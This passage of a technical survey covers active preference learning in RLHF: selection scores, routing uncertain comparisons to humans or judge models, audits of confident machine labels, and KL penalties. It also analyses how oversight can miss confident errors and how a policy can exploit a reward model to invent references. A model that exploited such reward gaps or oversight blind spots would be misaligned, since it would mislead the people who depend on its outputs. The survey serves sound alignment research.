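Ensemble disagreement is the oldest of these scores in preference training with neural networks. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The general idea of querying where a committee of models disagrees dates from 1992. Disagreement, measured as variance, is zero for the ibuprofen and citation pairs and about 0.11 for the Swahili pair.

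Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the labeler chooses the first response, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when $p = 0.5$. It can be computed from one reward model's prediction, or the average of several, so it can't distinguish the ibuprofen pair from the Swahili pair. A pipeline that ranks by entropy may spend much of its budget on comparisons where labelers will never agree.

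Expected information gain removes that part of the uncertainty. For $K$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and average $\bar p$, it is

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right, so it represents the aleatoric part. The difference estimates the epistemic part. For the Swahili pair, the individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. Subtracting this from the total of 1 bit leaves 0.35 bits.

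The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Each model starts with a weight of one third. If a labeler chooses the first Swahili response, the weights become 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, with the most weight on the model that best predicted that choice. A label for the ibuprofen pair leaves the weights unchanged because all three models predicted it equally well.

A label for the citation pair also leaves the weights unchanged, because the models were equally wrong. Refitting on that label would improve all three, but the formula measures only how much a label helps identify the best existing model. Neither the formula nor variance shows when all the models are wrong. The theorems about the pessimistic agent and the imitator avoid this case by assuming that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

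Muldrew and colleagues designed a score that would select the citation pair. The score is the absolute difference between the two responses' predicted rewards, and they query pairs where it is large. The difference is about 2.9 for the citation pair and zero for the ibuprofen pair. They chose this score because direct preference optimization weights each comparison by the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected. If the labeler contradicts a 95% prediction, the weight is 0.95, and if the labeler confirms it, the weight is 0.05. The method is therefore meant to find confident errors, but many of the labels it collects only confirm what the model already predicts.

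Muldrew and colleagues combine this score with the entropy of the language model's possible responses to a prompt, which is different from the entropy of the labeler's choice. A request for a limerick allows many responses, so the response entropy would probably be high even if the model could predict perfectly which limerick a labeler would prefer. They use response entropy to shortlist prompts, then pick the pairs with the largest reward gaps.

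Experimental design, a branch of statistics, scores a whole batch of comparisons together. Shen and colleagues represent each response by the features that the reward model computes just before its final layer. Their preferred criterion, D-optimality, selects the batch that maximizes

$$\det\Big(\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}\Big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is the current predicted probability. The determinant is large when the comparisons differ from one another. Suppose there are two features and two comparisons, both with $\hat p = 0.5$. If both comparisons differ only in the first feature, by one unit, the determinant is zero, because the labels would provide no information about the second feature. If one differs only in the first feature and the other only in the second, each by one unit,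 the determinant is 0.0625. The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ gives more weight to comparisons with uncertain outcomes. It is 0.25 for the ibuprofen and Swahili pairs and about 0.05 for the citation pair.

In ActiveDPO, Lin and colleagues apply a related idea to the language model itself. They compute how labeling a pair would change the model's weights, and pick the pair whose effect differs most from those of the pairs already chosen.

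Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that classical designs target the wrong kind of uncertainty when choosing which pairs to label. Suppose the reward gap is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. A criterion based on width would favor the first pair because its interval is four times as wide, even though the whole interval is above zero, so the preferred response is already known. Zhao and Jun would query the second pair, whose preferred response is still unknown. They report that this approach needs fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

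Their theoretical algorithm stops after a finite number of queries and, with high probability, predicts the preferred response in every pair. This guarantee assumes that no pair is exactly tied. If the ibuprofen pair were tied, a rule that keeps querying until the interval excludes zero might never finish with it.

### Experiments with human labels

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing queries by their disagreement score with choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving report that using the score reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks, though results varied widely between tasks.

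Gleave and Irving then tried the method on language. They took 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and hid the labels. At each step the pipeline drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one with the highest score, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried three scores: closeness to a 50% prediction, variance within an ensemble, and Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison that member scores highest. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

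The researchers attributed the 50% score's failure to noise, since some comparisons in this dataset are much noisier than others and the score would favor the noisy ones. Variance should have avoided that problem. To find out why it failed too, they trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from this model and checked whether the members disagreed more where their average prediction was further off. The correlation was weak, at about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error.

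Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. All started from the same pretrained language model, and models with a common origin may make the same mistakes, as the three models do on the citation pair. If so, low disagreement is poor evidence that a prediction is right. Their experiment covered only one task, and they note that choosing among existing pairs may understate the gain from generating new ones.

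*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) gives redundancy as another explanation. Labelers work in parallel, so a pipeline has to pick many comparisons before any answers come back. If a reward model is uncertain about one kind of prompt, the whole batch may consist of near-copies. When Melo and colleagues selected batches by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

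BAL-PM adds a second term to the selection score, which favors prompts unlike those already selected. It represents each prompt as a point, using the language model's internal features, and gives a higher score to points in sparsely covered regions. The pipeline updates this term after each selection, so the score for a near-copy of the last prompt drops immediately. The first term, information gain, stays fixed until the next refit.

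On the same Reddit data, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human labels than random selection to predict labelers' choices equally well. Selecting by information gain alone was again no better than random. Melo and colleagues also tested the reward models on comparisons of news summaries, which were not in the training pool. BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy there, and information gain alone also helped somewhat. The reduction on Reddit data stayed between 31% and 33% when they used base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

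With human labels, selecting comparisons by uncertainty about preferences did not reduce the number of labels needed on familiar text until Melo and colleagues combined it with a preference for variety, which is calculated from the prompts alone. They acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are scattered across the feature space. Both studies measured only how well the reward model predicted people's choices, and neither trained a policy.

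### Experiments with simulated labelers

Once training changes the policy, it produces new responses that existing labels don't cover. Comparing several scores over repeated runs also multiplies the number of labels needed. Most other experiments therefore use a model in place of the human labeler.

Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 to label comparisons. Before choosing it, they had it label 50 comparisons twice, and it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Their method raised the win rate of trained language models with about a billion parameters by 1 to 6% on average.

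In the ActiveDPO experiments, publicly available reward models trained on human feedback supplied the labels and graded the final policies. For a given number of labels, policies trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally scored highest. Muldrew and colleagues' method did worse than random selection on one of the language models. Lin and colleagues suggest that querying large reward gaps works early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong, but stops working once most of them are right.

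Lin and colleagues also found that the best comparisons depend on the model being trained. They tuned the same Gemma model on two sets of examples and trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Comparisons chosen for one model may therefore be a poor fit for its successor.

Shen and colleagues compared eight scores on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, with open-source reward models as labelers. The two D-optimal scores did best, and their results varied least between runs. They improved when the pipeline labeled fewer comparisons at a time and refitted more often. Every score did better when the labeler could compare responses to different prompts, and the entropy score gained the most.

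Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested whether a selection score that works well for training the reward model also works well for training the policy. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each write a response, an ensemble estimates the rewards, and a selection method picks one pair. The labeler is a large language model that grades each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Melikidze and colleagues then used each labeled dataset to train a policy by direct preference optimization and, separately, to train a new reward model. The numbers are gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

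| How the pipeline picks the pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be best (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One likely best, one likely worst (double reverse Thompson sampling) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
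| Always a large model's response over a small one's, with no judging (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.008 for the policy or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, picking the most uncertain pair was no better than picking at random for the reward model and clearly worse for the policy. Methods that selected for a large quality gap did much better. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons outperformed one trained on 60,000 random comparisons. The reduction in comparisons was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

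Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a pair with a clear winner gives the policy a less noisy signal than a pair of similar answers. Zhao and Jun instead recommend near-ties, but the two recommendations serve different goals. A pipeline has to resolve close calls to predict the winner of every pair, whereas many clear examples of better and worse answers may be enough to improve a policy.

DeltaQwen, which assumes that the larger of two models wrote the better response instead of asking an annotator, produced the policy with the best average in the table. Its lead came mostly from one benchmark of chat quality, and it did badly at training reward models and fell behind under two other policy-training methods. Even so, its result suggests that much of the policy's gain came from the contrast between responses, and that resolving doubts about preferences mattered less.

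DeltaUCB does use uncertainty, but optimistically. It scores each pair by the upper end of the ensemble's plausible range for the probability of a win. If we take the largest of the three predictions in the earlier example as this upper limit, the citation pair scores 0.95 and the Swahili pair 0.9. DeltaUCB would therefore select the citation pair for labeling, even though all the models agree on it.

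Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in labels. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the same win rate that ordinary offline training reached with 200,000. A reward model trained on human feedback simulated the human labeler. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than Gemma, and chose between the two responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The same reward model judged the final policies by comparing their responses to 1,000 new prompts with those of the original model.

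Choosing informative pairs was one of several differences between Asghari and colleagues' method and the offline baseline, in which the starting policy generated all the responses to be labeled. Their method also updates the policy after every 64 labels, so it collects comparisons of steadily better responses. Earlier methods with such frequent updates tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every response. A version with the frequent updates and the nudge, but with randomly chosen pairs, also did much better than offline training. The full method did better still, but the tenfold figure can't be credited to uncertainty alone.

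They also claim a thousandfold saving in labels, but this is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves, which imply that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion collected offline. Only 200,000 prompts were available for training, so the offline curve extends to 5,000 times the data it was fitted to.

The variance score in this experiment is essentially the one that failed for Gleave and Irving. Asghari and colleagues used a model about 20 times as large, 100 variants with fixed random parts, and simulated labels instead of human ones. They also chose from 120 fresh pairs instead of 16 old ones. Any of these changes might explain the different result. The variants share almost the whole reward model, so Gleave and Irving's concern about similar ensemble members also applies here, unless the random parts make the variants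 diverse enough.

A simulated labeler is also easier to learn from than a group of people. The Gemini-based simulator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the same formula the reward model assumes. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be complex, as human preferences may be. But its answers all reflect one set of preferences, whereas human labelers differ from one another and take shortcuts. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 human comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers thought that labelers under time pressure had favored copies because their accuracy was easy to check. A score that favors close calls may select more of the comparisons where people are likely to take this shortcut, and a simulator wouldn't show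 the effect.

### Saving labels as the goal

All of these studies give label efficiency as their reason for choosing which comparisons humans label. Lin and colleagues call it their primary goal, and the other studies report either how many labels a method saves or how much better a model gets with the same number of labels. Asghari and colleagues also connect their method to safety, calling efficient exploration a cornerstone "on the path to safe artificial superintelligence". They argue that developers need to gather the right data about human preferences, and they evaluate their method by its win rate for a given number of labels.

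Gleave and Irving's aims are closer to oversight. They wanted smaller datasets partly so that each label could be more reliable, which might have prevented the problem with copied summaries. They also proposed using the reward model's uncertainty during policy training to make the policy avoid responses whose reward is in doubt, which would make it more cautious without consulting a human. Asghari and colleagues expect some comparisons to become too difficult for people, and suggest that an AI system could help by giving a reason for preferring one response, which the labeler would then check.

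Choosing comparisons to save labels also affects which uncertain cases a person sees, because none of the scores includes the harm that a wrong preference could do. Suppose the three reward models estimate the probability that the first answer in a pair is better. They give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for two answers about a child's medicine dose, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for two limericks. The expected information gain is about 0.03 bits for the dose and 0.35 for the limericks, so a pipeline with one label left would use it on the limericks. A developer who wanted a person to check the dose would have to add the possible harm to the score.

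## Sending uncertain cases to humans and the rest to a machine

Active preference learning usually leaves most comparisons unlabeled. A pipeline can instead train on all of them by having a machine label the ones people don't. Deciding who labels each comparison is called routing, and the usual rule sends people the ones the model is unsure about. If the rule is a fixed threshold, the number of human labels isn't set in advance and rises when the model becomes less sure.

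### A threshold on the model's own confidence

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, propose active direct preference optimization (ADPO). Like ordinary direct preference optimization, it reads rewards off the policy's own probabilities:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For each pair of responses, the pipeline computes the gap $|r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)|$ and compares it with a threshold $\Gamma$. If the gap is smaller than $\Gamma$, the pipeline requests a human label. Otherwise the response with the higher reward becomes the winner, and the model trains on its own prediction as if a person had made the choice. (The paper's printed formula has the inequality the other way round, but its explanation and its query counts both fit this version.)

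Ji and colleagues set $\Gamma = 1.5$, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 82%. Suppose the gap is 0.4 for the ibuprofen pair, a 60% prediction, and 2.9 for the citation pair, in which a polished answer contains an invented reference. A person labels the ibuprofen pair, but the model labels the citation pair itself and prefers the answer with the invented reference.

At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every gap is zero and people label everything. The gaps widen as training proceeds. Self-labels speed this up because each one matches the gap's current direction, so training on it widens the gap further. Ji and colleagues also ran a version that discards confident comparisons instead of self-labeling them. With $\Gamma = 1.0$, that version used about 40,000 human labels, whereas ADPO used 16,000 because training on its own labels made the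 model confident sooner.

The test of ADPO used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons that already had labels, so a query meant looking up a label instead of asking a person. The scores are percentages on standard benchmarks.

| Threshold $\Gamma$ | Equivalent prediction | Labels queried | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Math (GSM8K) | Average of six benchmarks |
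|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 58.6 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 43.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 |
| None (ordinary training) | – | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.7 |

On average, ADPO with half the labels did slightly better than ordinary training with all of them, but scores on individual benchmarks shifted a lot. The model scored 27.9 on math before preference training. The version trained with the fewest queried labels scored lower than that, while its truthfulness score rose the most. These scores don't show how many of the self-labels were wrong.

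Ji and colleagues prove a limit on the number of queries that doesn't grow with the length of training, but they prove it for a different algorithm and acknowledge that the analysis doesn't apply to ADPO. The other algorithm assumes that reward is a linear function of known features, and it queries when earlier labels provide little information about the current pair. It never trains on its own labels, and its uncertainty is epistemic. ADPO's gap, like entropy, doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so ADPO would keep sending the ibuprofen pair to people.

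### Routing by predicted benefit, and by disagreement

Hybrid preference routing (HyPER), which Lester Miranda and co-authors published in 2025, routes comparisons by expected training results instead of the machine's doubt. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and machine labels, and chooses the routing with the best prediction. It could therefore leave uncertain comparisons with the machine if human labels on them add little, and could send a person some comparisons on which the machine is sure. Miranda and co-authors evaluated the resulting reward models, including by using them to pick the best of several responses, but left open whether the gains carry over to training a policy.

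Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the machine's mistakes by comparing two machines. Their procedure runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The pipeline ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label each one received.
4. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the pipeline flips the label without consulting anyone. People label the comparisons just above that region.
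5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the GPT-4o labels that the old reward model agreed with most. The pipeline then ranks everything again.

The reward model learns the dominant patterns in GPT-4o's labels, so a label that breaks the pattern is probably a mistake. But a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently becomes part of the pattern. If GPT-4o always preferred polished answers with invented references, the reward model would learn to prefer them too, and the citation pair would rank near the top, where no human would review it.

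The labels people supplied made a large difference. On a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, agreement with the reference labels rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% after people labeled 6% of the comparisons. In a separate test that started from the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised the reward model from 75.0% to 87.7% with human labels, but only to 75.7% without them.

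However, those reference labels weren't purely human. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human choices, then reversed every choice it contradicted, which was 25% of the choices in the conversation dataset and 20% in a dataset of summaries. They regarded these choices as labeler noise, and a policy trained on the reversed labels did win more often according to an AI judge (55.7% against 51.0%). Still, when the pipeline in this experiment consulted "a human", it sometimes got the opposite of what the person had chosen.

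### When the more trusted party is another model

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send uncertain cases to a stronger model instead of to people. Their reward model, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compares two responses and also outputs an uncertainty score. The score starts at 1 and grows with a pair's distance from the training data, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. They left out aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the preferences themselves, because a better judge can't resolve it. When the score exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers and may declare a tie.

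They compared this rule with sending the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random, on a benchmark of 11,943 comparisons called RM-Bench:

| Threshold | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, routed by uncertainty | Accuracy, routed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 242 (2.0%) | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 1,285 (10.7%) | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 3,188 (26.7%) | 76.6% | 73.5% |
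| 1.30 | 5,270 (44.1%) | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Judge everything | 11,943 (100%) | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty score finds pairs where the judge helps more than average, but the gain was smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues used the combination to train a policy. With 21,363 calls to the judge, covering 18.3% of pairs, the policy won 29.8% of its comparisons on one chat benchmark, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge. On another benchmark, random routing sometimes did as well or better.

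The judge's verdict replaces the reward model's prediction in the policy update. The reward model doesn't learn from the verdict, so a similar pair would trigger another call to the judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues say the method could be extended by retraining the reward model on the verdicts or by sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

This pipeline retains only limited deference to humans. People's preferences shape the reward model through 6,766 training comparisons. When a pair is unlike those comparisons, the pipeline uses DeepSeek-R1 as the judge instead of the reward model, so those human choices count for less as cases become less familiar. People still write the judge's instructions and can replace it, but they don't decide any of the uncertain cases themselves.

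Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be any policy known to be safe, so a strong model might serve instead of a human. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 is right 78.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the reward model alone. But the benchmark measures accuracy on questions with known answers, which is little evidence of whether DeepSeek-R1 would be safe to trust on unfamiliar ones.

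There is also evidence that a second model is a weaker check than a group of people with similar accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The errors of people and models were less correlated (0.41) than those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60). On held-out questions, at least one party was right 78 to 79% of the time when people were paired with a model, compared with 74.9% when the two models were paired. A pipeline that sends uncertain cases to another model instead of people therefore loses some of the corrections people could have made.

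### Forty wrong labels

Under any routing rule of this kind, people don't see the mistakes the machine makes when it is confident. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons fall below the confidence threshold and go to people, and the machine labels the other 800. If the machine is right on 95% of those, 40 wrong labels enter training without a person seeing them.

Moving the threshold trades human labels for errors. To see the rate of exchange, suppose the machine's accuracy varies with its confidence as follows, and count as wrong any label that differs from what most labelers would choose:

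| Confidence band | Comparisons | Machine's accuracy | Machine's errors | Human labels per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 200 | 65% | 70 | 2.9 |
| Second | 200 | 88% | 24 | 8.3 |
| Third | 200 | 95% | 10 | 20 |
| Highest | 400 | 98.5% | 6 | 67 |

When people label only the lowest band, the 40 remaining errors are the 24, 10 and 6 in the higher bands. Doubling the human labels to 400 leaves 16 errors, and 600 labels leave 6. Removing the last 6 takes another 400 labels. A developer who wants to save labels will stop well before that, which is reasonable if the numbers really look like this.

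Forty errors in 800 isn't a high rate for preference data. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. But when labelers disagree at random, their mistakes partly cancel, whereas a machine's confident mistakes tend to have a common cause. If most of the 40 errors favor polished answers with invented references, they train the policy to invent references.

The table also assumes that people always give the right label. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided committees were right only 36.7% of the time on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the comparison to isolate the effect of the assistance, but the gap is a reason not to show labelers the machine's answer before they give their own.

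### When confidence is wrong

The arithmetic above holds only if the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions it makes with 95% confidence, for example, are right 95% of the time. Suppose the machine reports 98.5% confidence on the top band but is right on only 90% of it. The band then contains 40 errors instead of 6, and the pipeline with 200 human labels leaves 74 errors in total. The change would not show up in anything the pipeline computes from its own confidence. Raising the threshold until people label 600 comparisons still leaves those 40 errors, because the added labels all go to comparisons outside the top band.

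Recalibration, which rescales the confidence scores to match observed accuracy, fixes only part of this. If answers given with 98.5% confidence are right 90% of the time, rescaling can correct the figure but can't identify which tenth of them are wrong. That requires wrong answers to score lower than right ones, and Shi and colleagues found that rescaling didn't necessarily improve this ranking. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling method and human–AI pairing. They chose the best of their routing rules for each combination after the fact, and accuracy still averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the human alone or the machine alone, whichever was more accurate. These were safety judgments rather than preference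 labels, so the result may not transfer exactly, but it directly tests the assumption that confidence shows where people are needed.

Measured error rates for confident preference labels are scarce, but the RM-Bench results allow a rough lower bound. At the 1.30 threshold the reward model kept 55.9% of the pairs, and sending those to the judge as well would have raised overall accuracy by 6.2 points. The reward model was therefore about 11 points less accurate than the judge on the pairs it kept. Since the judge's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the reward model was wrong on at least about 11% of the pairs it was confident about. This figure is approximate because the benchmark's average gives its four subject areas equal weight. The same calculation on an easier benchmark, RewardBench, gives a lower bound of only about 1%. RM-Bench deliberately includes pairs whose style misleads reward models,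 so it is useful for finding confident errors but not for estimating how common they are in ordinary data.

In *RLTHF*, the final reward model for the conversation dataset agreed with the reference labels on 89.6% of test comparisons. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then used it to relabel all 161,000 training comparisons. If it was equally accurate there, about 17,000 of the new labels were wrong.

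### What random audits would add

The obvious remedy is to have people label a random sample of the confident cases. In the original example, checking 100 of the 800 would turn up about five errors, an estimated error rate of 5%, give or take two points. In the overconfident version, it would turn up about nine, a difference the confidence scores alone can't reveal.

Auditing 100 of the 800 comparisons is an inefficient way to remove errors. The same 100 labels would remove 12 errors if used on the second confidence band. A pipeline designed only for label efficiency will therefore never include an audit, so someone has to set labels aside for one. A sample of this size can also miss a rare problem. If eight of the 800 comparisons share a flaw, there is about a one in three chance that the sample contains none of them.

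Labeling mistakes by the auditors make the audit results harder to interpret. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the auditors are independently wrong 10% of the time, they will disagree on about 14% of the sample, and most of the apparent machine errors will be the auditors' own. Collecting several labels per audited comparison would help with random mistakes, but not with a bias that the auditors share with the machine, such as a liking for polished answers. *JABER* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from routing, one that starts from a label already assigned and concerns which check to perform next.

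Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues include a small audit in *RLTHF*. Before the first round of human labeling, people check less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the region where the reward model agrees most strongly with GPT-4o. For the conversation dataset, that is at most about 160 comparisons. If people often disagreed with GPT-4o's labels, that would mean it had misunderstood the task, and the developers would rewrite its instructions. The researchers never saw this happen. A check this small can catch a widespread misunderstanding, but it can't reliably find a flaw that affects one confident label in a thousand.

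A cheaper way to look for confident errors is to ask other models. Ding and colleagues had a small model predict the preferences of simulated people, and used three larger models to estimate how wrong each prediction was likely to be. If the small model gives probability $p$ to the first response and the larger models give it $\mu$ on average, the score is

$$\mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

A prediction of 0.5 always scores 0.25. A prediction of 0.95 scores only 0.05 if the larger models also predict 0.95, but 0.72 if they predict 0.2. Sending the highest-scoring comparisons for labeling therefore catches confident predictions that the larger models contradict, which a threshold on the small model's confidence would miss. On one of the paper's datasets, replacing 20% of the predictions with true labels removed 47% of the squared prediction error when the comparisons were chosen by this score,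 27% when they were chosen by entropy, and 20% when they were chosen at random. The labels were synthetic, and the method depends on the larger models being right where the small one is wrong.

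## Staying close to a reference policy

Queries to labelers affect the policy only through the reward model. The KL penalty connects the policy to people more directly, because it discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy that learned by imitating people. In InstructGPT, the reference policy was trained first to predict internet text and then to copy the contractors' example answers. One could therefore see the KL penalty as a form of deference, since the policy does roughly what a person might have done unless the reward for doing something else outweighs the penalty.

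Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why KL divergence suits this idea better than some alternatives. The penalty is high when the trained policy gives a large probability to a response that the reference policy considers very unlikely. If the reference probability is zero, the penalty is infinite when the trained policy gives the response any probability. They prove that a limit on total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, works differently. Under that limit, the only actions whose probability rises are the ones that maximize reward, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

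### The optimum as a Bayesian update

How close the penalty keeps the policy depends on the formula for the best policy, the one that direct preference optimization rearranges. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) includes a short proof of it. Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. We want the probabilities $q(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y q(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

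and add up to one. To enforce the total, add $\lambda\big(\sum_y q(y) - 1\big)$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Then differentiate with respect to each $q(y)$ and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta + \lambda = 0$$

The last two terms are the same for every response, so $\log\big(q(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ equals $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one gives

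$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave in $q$, so there is no other optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. The training objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from $\pi^*$, so improving the objective moves the policy closer to the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their account, the penalty is meant to preserve the original model's fluency and variety.

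Under the Bayesian reading, the policy starts from what people write and updates only on the reward. This seems to strengthen the case for deference, but a posterior can end up far from its prior. The "evidence" is a score that the developer has divided by $\beta$, and it counts equally whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is an imperfect proxy that policies can exploit, and that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

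### From one in 10,000 to 69%

Consider again the polished answer with an invented reference. Suppose the reference policy gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the reward model scores it 10 points above every other response, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives it a probability of

$$\frac{0.0001 \times e^{10}}{0.0001 \times e^{10} + 0.9999} = \frac{2.203}{3.203} \approx 0.69$$

The policy now invents a reference about two times in three, and the system never asks a human. The KL divergence is 5.7, which gives a penalty of 5.7 points at this weight, while the average reward rises by 6.9. With $\beta = 0.02$, a reward lead of only 0.2 points would have the same effect.

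Nothing in the formula depends on how sure the reward model is. If an ensemble's scores for the answer ranged from –5 to 25 and the pipeline used their average of 10, the policy would be exactly the same. What restrains the policy is the reference probability:

| Reference probability | Probability under the best policy (lead of 10, $\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
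| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% |
| 0 | 0 |

The penalty therefore protects well against responses that people would never write, provided the reference policy gives them a probability close enough to zero.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator often can't give such responses a low enough probability. This is partly because KL divergence is asymmetric. Imitation training keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, averaged over what the person does. The training loss therefore rises a lot if the imitator gives too little probability to something the person does, but only slightly if it leaves a little probability on things the person never does. The KL penalty keeps the policy's divergence from the imitator small, averaged over what the policy does. Keeping both divergences small doesn't limit the policy's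 divergence from the person.

In the example, suppose a careful human writer would never invent a reference, and an otherwise perfect imitator does so 1 time in 10,000. The writer's KL divergence from the imitator is then only 0.0001 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Yet training can raise the probability of an invented reference from 0.01% to 69%, and the policy's divergence from the writer is infinite, because the policy does something the writer never would.

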